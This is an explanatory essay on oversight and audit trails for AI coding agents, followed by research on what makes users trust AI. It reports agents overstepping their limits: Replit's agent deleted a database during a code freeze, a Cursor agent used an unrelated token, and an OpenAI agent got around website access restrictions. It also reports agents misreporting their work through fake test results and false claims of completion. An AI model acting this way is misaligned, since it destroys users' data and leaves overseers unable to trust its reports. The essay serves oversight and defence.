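Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge each of the agent's actions while doing their own task, and the agent produces more text than anyone can read. They therefore rely on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. They then understand less of what the agent has built, which makes them worse at judging its next action. Bainbridge made the same argument about process plants. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce plans that tired people approve easily.

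Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from studies of tasks such as essay writing. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports their claim that attention fades, but it happened within a single session, so it cannot show that people lose the skill permanently.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep people capable of reviewing an agent's work. Organisations could rotate reviewers, require breaks, and plant known errors in the work to see who notices. Agents could present changes in batches instead of asking about each step. The researchers admit that users may dislike tools that slow them down, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

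Anthropic replies that good oversight means being "in a position to intervene when it matters", and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Its later test supports this, because 86% of the planted commands got past people who had to approve them. But Mitchell and colleagues also think constant requests fail. They disagree with Anthropic about whether to improve the requests or stop making most of them. The test could not settle this disagreement because it compared the check only with the ordinary requests. Yan's results suggest that people do better with a few clear requests, at least in short sessions.

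Anthropic's reply also depends on somebody being there to intervene. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and that it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three sets of code changes for him to review in the morning. A user who is asleep can't interrupt an agent. The user can read the code the next day, but needs a log of the agent's actions to learn what else it did. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited those actions.

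## Records of what an AI agent did: the Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. When he asked the agent what had happened, it gave a mixture of true and false answers, including the false claim that the data could not be recovered.

### How Lemkin lost and recovered his data

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, used Replit to build an app. Replit's users describe the app they want in ordinary language and an agent builds it, which developers call vibe coding. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had a prototype within hours. Within days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". On 18 July he complained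 that the agent was hiding bugs with made-up data and false test reports.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces the messages he received on the ninth day. The agent first told him that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since his last visit. When he asked whether it had deleted the database, it said yes. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. In another reply, the agent called the loss irreversible.

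On 19 July, however, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, had restored the database. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes. The agent had no access to that documentation, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent's false statement about rollback may therefore have come from missing information, although Lemkin called it a lie. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration containing real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

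The freeze existed only as text in the chat, and nothing in the software enforced it. Testing and the live app also shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so a mistake in testing could destroy live data. Although he trusted the agent less, he went back to using Replit on 19 July, before the company had fixed either problem. The next day he wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in such a tool, and by his account the agent broke his latest freeze seconds later.

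### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", refunded Lemkin and promised an investigation. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback function and started work on a planning mode. Lemkin replied "Mega improvements - love it!", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Tessl, a software company, later described the finished planning mode as read-only, so the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr still doubted that this was a true freeze, and advised businesses to keep such tools away from critical systems for now.

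Under the rules in Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify a live database and can only read a copy of it. But if the agent deletes a table from the test database, the live database also loses that table when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. The last safeguard is therefore a person reading a request. Relying on this worked badly for coding agents' permission prompts, although people publish an app far less often than they approve commands.

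Two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) introduced four autonomy levels, the highest of which offers "completely autonomous planning". Separating the databases had made this less risky than in July, because the agent could no longer directly destroy live data.

### Why an agent's explanation is not an audit trail

An audit trail records each action as it happens, but when a user asks an agent what it did, a language model generates new text from the parts of the conversation and system it has access to. The text may be accurate, but it also depends on the question. Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the reply repeated his phrase almost word for word.

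Masad's statement independently confirmed the deletion. Other parts of the agent's explanation were wrong or doubtful. It described the data as permanently lost and referred to "months" of destroyed work on a project that was nine days old, though some of the data may have been older. It also gave panic as a cause. People often blame their mistakes on panic, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation whether or not anything like panic occurred. An engineer trying to prevent another deletion would learn more from the exact command and the permission that allowed it than from this explanation.

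Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database. People's accounts also need checking. SaaStr links his eleven all-caps warnings to the freeze, while The Register links them to a database of 4,000 fictional people. A record of his instructions would show which is right.

### An agent with its user's credentials

A case from April 2026 raised a different problem, because the agent used a credential that its user had created for something else. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes what happened at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent in the tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working on a test version. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file and used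 it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. He complained that Railway offered no way to limit what its tokens could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side, which is that narrower tokens existed but the company had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Railway's system handled the agent's request as it would have handled a request from a person or a script. A record of the token alone would therefore identify PocketOS's account but not who or what had used the token.

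Crane, too, asked the agent for an explanation, and he presented its answer as "the agent on the record, in writing". The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. That guess may be the true cause, but the agent's answer is weak evidence for it. The command is much better evidence of what happened. Crane and Abdelwahab both published it and agree about what it did, despite their dispute over who was to blame.

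### What a usable record contains

For incidents like these, an audit trail needs at least six things. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.

| What the record needs | What it would settle in these cases |
|---|---|
| The instruction | What Lemkin forbade, and when |
| The permission in force | Whether the PocketOS token could delete storage |
| Each action and its result | Which command ran and what it removed |
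| The time | Whether the data disappeared before or after Lemkin's last visit |
| The identity of the agent and its principal | Whether the agent or a person used the token |
| Storage the agent cannot alter | Whether the agent could have changed the record afterwards |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, also recommend logging an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Reasoning saved before an action is more useful than an explanation written afterwards, because later questions cannot influence it. But the model also generates this reasoning as text, and it may leave out what determined the action.

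An agent can carry its own credential, with proof of whom it acts for, instead of posing as its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that the receiving site can verify where they came from.

In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) argues that software outside the model should decide whether to allow an action and record the decision. She also wants a record of what the agent read beforehand. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A list of the agents' commands would show the attack but not which messages led to it.

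Detailed logs can contain passwords and private data, so organisations have to protect them separately. Goli would accept much less detailed records for an agent that only summarises public documents.

Even a complete record is useful only once someone looks at it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government website and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible, learned of it only on 10 September, 84 days later. By contrast, when an agent misbehaved during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual traffic and staff contained the incident within an hour.

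### How a hash chain reveals an edit

An agent with enough access to delete a database may also be able to edit a log stored beside it. One remedy is to send each entry to separate storage that accepts additions but no changes. Another is a hash chain, which makes later edits detectable.

A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. With three entries e₁, e₂ and e₃, and a vertical bar for joining texts together,

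h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ | e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ | e₃).

In the invented example below, someone changes "delete" to "read" in entry 2. Real codes are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, user: change nothing | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14, agent: delete customer table | b402 | 5fd9 |
| 3 | 09:15, database: command completed | e83a | 16c7 |

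Anyone who recalculates the codes finds that entry 2 gives 5fd9, while the log still contains b402. If the forger replaces b402 with 5fd9, entry 3 no longer matches, because its code was calculated from b402. The forger can recalculate entry 3's code too, which makes the log consistent again, but the log now ends in 16c7.

To detect this, someone must have kept the original final code, e83a, where the forger could not reach it. Without an outside copy, a forger who controls the log can rebuild all of it, or delete entry 3 and leave a consistent chain of two entries. The logging system therefore has to send its latest code to another party regularly. If it does so once an hour, a forger can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries unnoticed.

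A hash chain cannot show that a log's entries were true when written or that the log is complete. If Lemkin's agent had kept its own log, it might have described the database as mysteriously empty, and the chain would have preserved that description unchanged. An action that nobody recorded would leave no gap in the codes. Separate records help with both problems. If the database's own log contains a deletion that the agent's log lacks, at least one of the two logs is wrong.

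### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

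Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it is behaving abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. The system's design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

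The article ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and does not require a person to approve every action. It is less clear how far the article allows unattended operation, because people must also be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is hard to test whether oversight is effective. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but not that they would notice an error in time. Anthropic's testers, for example, were able to refuse every dangerous command but let most of them through. Experiments with real overseers could show whether they catch errors in time, but such experiments are expensive, and a result from one workplace may not apply in another or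 after a software update.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. One high-risk group, listed in Annex III of the act, includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Another is AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that builds an ordinary customer database, as Lemkin's did, would normally fall outside both groups, but one that screens job applicants could fall within the first.

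None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for the Annex III group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Undo compared with a log

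Being able to undo a mistake limits the loss, and a log helps people explain the mistake. Lemkin got his data back without knowing why the agent had deleted it. Replit could also prevent a repeat without knowing the cause, by keeping the agent away from live data. No one could undo the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, and engineers needed the flight recorder to find out what to redesign.

A backup can undo a deletion only if the deletion doesn't destroy the backup too. Crane found that Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion seemed to have destroyed both. He used a copy that was three months old. Railway also kept emergency copies elsewhere, and Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the company's data had since been restored. But by then the rental firms had already had customers arrive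 whose bookings they had no record of, and PocketOS had spent a day reconstructing reservations from payments and emails.

Deletions can also be reversed only for a limited time. Railway's website had already given users 48 hours to reverse one, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. The company has since extended the delay to those requests. Replit's *Data recovery* offers users of its Core plan seven days of history for a live database. Neither period is long enough if nobody notices an agent's mistake for a month, and restoring data can't recall a private file that an agent has already sent to someone.

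A log makes an undo more useful. Suppose that an agent damages some customer records at 10:00, the user notices at 16:00, and the business takes 20 orders an hour. Restoring the copy from 09:59 repairs the records but erases

6 × 20 = 120 orders.

A log would let the user find the damaged records and restore only those, or restore everything and re-enter the 120 orders. If there were no log, the user might not even know which copy was the last good one.

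### Whether users read the records

OpenAI has proposed giving users an action ledger, a readable list of what an agent did, so that they can check its work without approving each step. Bengio and colleagues recommend something similar. But users might not read it. Lemkin and Crane both asked the agent to explain when something went wrong.

Wu and colleagues' survey combines keeping a log and checking it in a single figure, so it does not show how many people read their logs. It also cannot show whether having a log leads people to delegate more, since developers who already delegate more have more reason to keep one. A better test would give randomly chosen users a log, record how often they opened it, and compare how much work they delegated with how much users without a log delegated.

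## Surveys and experiments on what moves users' trust

In surveys, most people want an AI agent to do some of the work, and few want to hand over everything. Researchers have also run experiments that change what participants know about a system and measure how their trust changes. Information about a system's results usually changed participants' trust, while certificates and labels did so only in some experiments. Most of these experiments used imaginary systems and put nothing of the participants' own at risk.

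### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, such as booking travel and coping with emotional distress. Each person judged one task from each area, giving 2,601 answers.

The survey asked how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks and least willing to hand over mental health tasks, where 32% of answers were "none". On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent working alone (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI working together (3.43).

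People who wanted at least some automation also described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find times for an appointment but ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the agent to do the work while they keep the final say. However, only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. The question did not ask about control, so others may have wanted it without saying so.

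Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each extra point of trust went with about half a point more delegation, after adjusting for the kind of task and people's general attitude to AI. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference. But people rated trust and delegation in the same sitting, and someone who likes the idea of automating a task may rate both highly, so the survey can't show that raising people's trust would make them delegate more. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, with 62% viewing it positively.

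### Regretting an action that went well

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
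| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people accept the work's quality but regret that the agent acted without their approval. A milder form appeared when the agent saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

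Students were happy to let the agent choose the assignment, even though a mistake there would have mattered more than a clumsy email. They could check its choice before submitting anything, but they could not take back an email once someone had received it. The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, though they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect its quality.

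Fifteen students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Users of coding agents often stop reading such prompts, but they may see hundreds of them, while each student sent one email. People might keep reading previews if the agent showed them only before irreversible actions. The study's sessions lasted about 45 minutes each, which was too short to test this.

People may also behave less selectively than they say they would. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what 73 students did in an app for managing a website. Fifty of them had an AI assistant and could delegate a task to it or do it by hand. The researchers found no significant link between the kind of task and how much students delegated, even though deleting a user is riskier than looking one up. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation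 in how much they used the assistant. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers.

The students in this experiment were working on a test website, so a wrong deletion did them no harm. Half of those with an assistant were told to use it as much as possible. The students might have taken more care with their own files.

### An adviser with a certificate, a proof or neither

Surveys of what people want do not show which evidence would change their minds. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested this with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to let an adviser at an online bank invest.

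Each participant saw one of four advisers. Three were versions of the same AI, FinBot. The first had no assurance, and the second had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections. The third had formal verification, a mathematical proof like the one for the software on Paris line 14. For an investment program, engineers might prove that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. The fourth adviser was a human with professional certification.

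| Adviser | People | Trust, 1 to 5 | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Assurance accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in trust among people who saw an AI adviser, and the two versions with assurance scored slightly lower on trust than the one without. Assurance did make people feel they understood the adviser better, and that rating rose from 2.95 with no assurance to 3.30 with the proof.

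The investment result is less clear. On average, people gave the verified adviser €4,346 more than the adviser with no assurance, but individual investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,360. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is

4,346 ± 1.96 × 31,360 × √(1/129 + 1/133), or about −€3,200 to €11,900.

The proof may therefore have had no effect on investment, or may have increased it by as much as 12% of the inheritance. The €15,000 difference in medians is weak evidence of an effect, because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few changed answers can shift the median a lot. A test that compares ranks instead of averages also found no significant difference.

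The researchers then told participants that five years had passed. A randomly chosen half learned that their investment had gained 10% a year, and the rest that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 or shrunk to about €42,900.

Trust in the adviser was 1.25 standard deviations higher among people who heard of a gain than among those who heard of a loss. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the gain group would trust the adviser more than a random person from the loss group about 81% of the time. The gap in perceived dependability was slightly larger, at 1.36 standard deviations.

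Comparing a gain with a loss makes an adviser's results look more powerful than assurance, because nobody in the experiment saw an adviser that had failed its certification. The published averages imply that trust rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 after a gain and fell to about 2.5 after a loss, so a gain alone still raised trust, while a certificate or proof did not.

### How much one result should count

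A single five-year result is weak evidence about an adviser, because markets affect good and bad advisers alike. Suppose that a good adviser makes money over five years 80% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time. A client who thinks the adviser equally likely to be good or poor should believe, after a gain, that the chance of a good one is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%,

and after a loss

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%.

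These are modest changes from 50%, and the researchers gave participants even more reason for caution by telling them that market conditions had contributed to the result. Tausch and colleagues warn that people who judge an adviser this way may trust it too much after a lucky gain and too little after an unlucky loss.

A loss also doesn't contradict the proof, which could show that the adviser respects a client's attitude to risk but not that share prices will rise. The researchers found no clear sign that people felt more let down by an adviser that came with strong assurance, though they had expected this.

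### Labels that raised trust

Other researchers have found that assurance does raise trust when it comes as a simple label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Participants rated their trust in two AI systems from 0 to 100, one that made high-stakes decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or approving a loan, and one that had a minor job, such as recommending music. They then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated both systems again as if each had earned it.

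With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People still trusted the labeled high-stakes systems less than the unlabeled low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 points for the high-stakes group and 5 points for the low-stakes group.

These gains may overstate the label's effect, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. People who answer the same question again after reading about a label can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. Only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns. In interviews with 12 other people, some pointed out that the label did not cover how often the AI was right, and worried that it could encourage blind trust.

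De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, showed different people different versions to avoid the problem of repeated ratings. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job with a company that used an AI called MyJob to evaluate applications. People who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated MyJob's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a simple label raised the rating by about two points, and a label that listed the principles behind it raised it by 2.6.

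The third experiment is the best of the three because its 846 participants matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The effect was smaller, with competence ratings of 5.06 for labelled systems and 4.27 for unlabelled ones. Labels also raised intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that labels mattered more when the stakes were high.

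Labels also made unlabelled systems seem less competent. After seeing a labelled system, people rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. If certification is slow or expensive, a safe product could lose users merely because it has not yet been certified.

Who issues a seal may matter as much as the seal itself. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals on AI systems had no general effect on trust, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants were not randomly assigned to trust the institution, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants most wanted verification, but they found seals for verified systems the hardest to understand.

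Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for driver-assistance software that used one word or the other. "Trustworthy" made the software seem slightly easier to use and more benevolent than "reliable" did, but it did not change people's general trust in the software or their intention to use it. Every participant read one of the two words, so the experiment can't show how either compares with no description.

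### Outcome feedback compared with explanations

Developers often hope that people will trust an AI system more if it explains its predictions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with outcome feedback, telling people what actually happened. Its two experiments included 1,511 people in total, who earned more for accurate answers.

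Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each answer whether the couple had wanted a second date, and some got both the chart and the outcome.

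The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, which they call the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has given the AI's estimate a weight of (40 − 60) ÷ (40 − 80) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and 1 means copying it. Ahn and colleagues call this weight behavioural trust, but it measures what people do with the advice, so it is closer to reliance.

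Outcome feedback increased reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, but only one of the four estimates was statistically significant, and that result disappeared when the researchers changed a detail of how they calculated the weights.

People relied on the AI more, but their calibration did not improve much. Feedback made their predictions slightly more accurate in the first experiment but had no significant effect in the second. Feedback also made people overreact. The share of answers that went further than the AI had advised, as when someone hears 80% and says 95%, rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's advice rose from 3% to 7%. People tended to go against the AI after they had followed it on an earlier couple and learned that their own first estimate was better. Like the investors, they gave too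 much weight to a single result.

### Why the experiments disagree

The effects are easier to compare in standard deviations. The figures below are calculated from the averages and spreads that the researchers report.

| Study | What people saw | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Tausch and colleagues | Certificate, compared with no assurance | −0.12 |
| Tausch and colleagues | Proof, compared with no assurance | −0.13 |
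| Tausch and colleagues | Gain, compared with loss | 1.25 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Label, compared with the same system before | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Label, compared with no label | 0.66 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Outcome feedback, compared with none | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Ahn and colleagues | Explanation, compared with none | 0.09 to 0.15 |

Neither the label studies nor the investment experiment put participants' own money or careers at risk, so the lack of real stakes cannot explain why labels raised trust in some studies while the certificate and proof did not. In the investment experiment, the AI adviser with no assurance scored just over halfway up the trust scale, as did the unlabelled systems in de Almeida's third experiment on their own scale, so there was still room for assurance to raise trust.

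The wording may explain more of the conflict between the two studies. Tausch and colleagues told people that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly, and that the proof did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues told people that experts had checked a system against criteria for trustworthy AI, but mentioned no limits. If this difference caused the conflict, labels raise trust partly by letting people assume more than an auditor has checked.

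People also notice a label more when they can compare. Scharowski and colleagues had people rate the same system before and after seeing its label, and de Almeida's third experiment told everyone that some AI systems had earned a label, and whether theirs was one of them. By contrast, each investor saw a single adviser and had no reason to think others were better or worse. Shoppers can often compare because they see labelled and unlabelled products side by side, but someone using an agent their employer has already chosen is less likely to have that chance.

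Unfamiliarity probably also reduced the proof's effect on trust. Few investors would have known what formal verification is, and the researchers explained it only briefly. TÜV is a familiar name, but it had not yet begun to certify AI, so people who trust it to inspect brakes may have doubted whether it could judge an investment program. If the effect of an assurance depends mainly on who issues it, as the study by Wischnewski and colleagues suggests, a new kind of certificate from an established body may have little influence at first.

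Investors can see a gain or loss in euros without any background knowledge, and they hired the adviser to make gains. They can learn from a certificate only if they know what the auditor tested and believe that the auditor was competent and independent. Regulators in aviation and rail have the expertise to ask for that evidence and judge it, but most users do not.

It also matters whether researchers record survey answers or behaviour, because the two can differ widely, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX. The label studies asked only what people thought and intended. In the investment experiment, trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. Ahn and colleagues measured decisions that affected participants' pay, so their finding about feedback is the most relevant to reliance, although it concerns dating advice.

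Tausch and colleagues are planning a follow-up with financial incentives and a fuller explanation of verification. If the proof still has no effect, participants' unfamiliarity with verification and the lack of financial stakes will be much weaker explanations for the result.

### Rare failures and failures that users miss

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a system that almost always works and occasionally causes a disaster. Participants in the dating experiment saw ten scored results from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, so most saw it make mistakes. If a system fails once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing even one failure in ten tasks is

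1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

The other 99% of participants would see a record with no failures, whether the failure would waste a minute or destroy a business. The loss in the investment experiment was disappointing but far from ruinous.

The experiments were also too short to study unattended use. Five hypothetical years passed between two screens, so participants had no time to stop checking the adviser or to give it more money month by month. Users of coding agents, by contrast, changed how they supervised the agents over hundreds of sessions.

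In real use, people may not notice the failures that matter most. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted the complaints they found into 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding instructions, falsely reporting that a job was finished, and running for hours without progress. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read about five of the 23 kinds. The failures that users rated as most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

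Memory was also unreliable. When asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of such a failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Reading examples helped them remember. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind, so the figures for individual kinds are rough.

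Only one of 14 people said that an agent had exposed private information. Such leaks may be rare, or users may not find out about them. A survey can't show which is true, and the users can't tell either. If they judge an agent by the track record they know about, hidden failures will make them trust it too much, even if they reason perfectly about what they have seen.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

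A field experiment could test these influences over a longer period. Researchers would recruit volunteers who already let an agent handle their own email, files and bookings, and follow them for six months. For each volunteer, they would decide at random whether to provide

- an undo for the agent's actions,
- a report from an independent tester,
- a readable log of what the agent did,
- a weekly count of its failures across all volunteers.

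Assigning each of the four features separately would create 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and half of all volunteers would have any given feature. The main measure would be how much work people let the agent do while they were away. Researchers would also record which permissions people granted and whether they ever opened the log. They would ask about trust every month to see how well the answers predicted behaviour.

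To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

people with each feature and 392 without it, or 784 in all. Suppose that each gives the agent ten tasks a day for 180 days and that it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. There would be about 141 serious mistakes. But the people who delegate most would suffer most of them, so researchers could not simply compare those who had experienced a mistake with those who had not.

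Researchers could stage failures for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. The agent might appear to delete a folder that the researchers had already copied, or to send a private message that was never delivered. Some failures would be immediately obvious, while others would be visible only to someone who read the log or looked for the missing file. Volunteers would agree in advance that some failures might be staged, without knowing which. Researchers could then measure how much unattended work volunteers took away from the agent after a failure and how long they waited before giving it back.

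To test whether an undo softens that reaction, the researchers would have to compare the effect of a failure on volunteers who have an undo with its effect on those who don't. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects would take four times as many volunteers, or about 3,100.

Volunteers who know that a failure may be staged might react more calmly than they otherwise would. Researchers also can't ethically stage a failure that ruins or injures someone, so evidence about how people respond to such failures will still have to come from real accidents.
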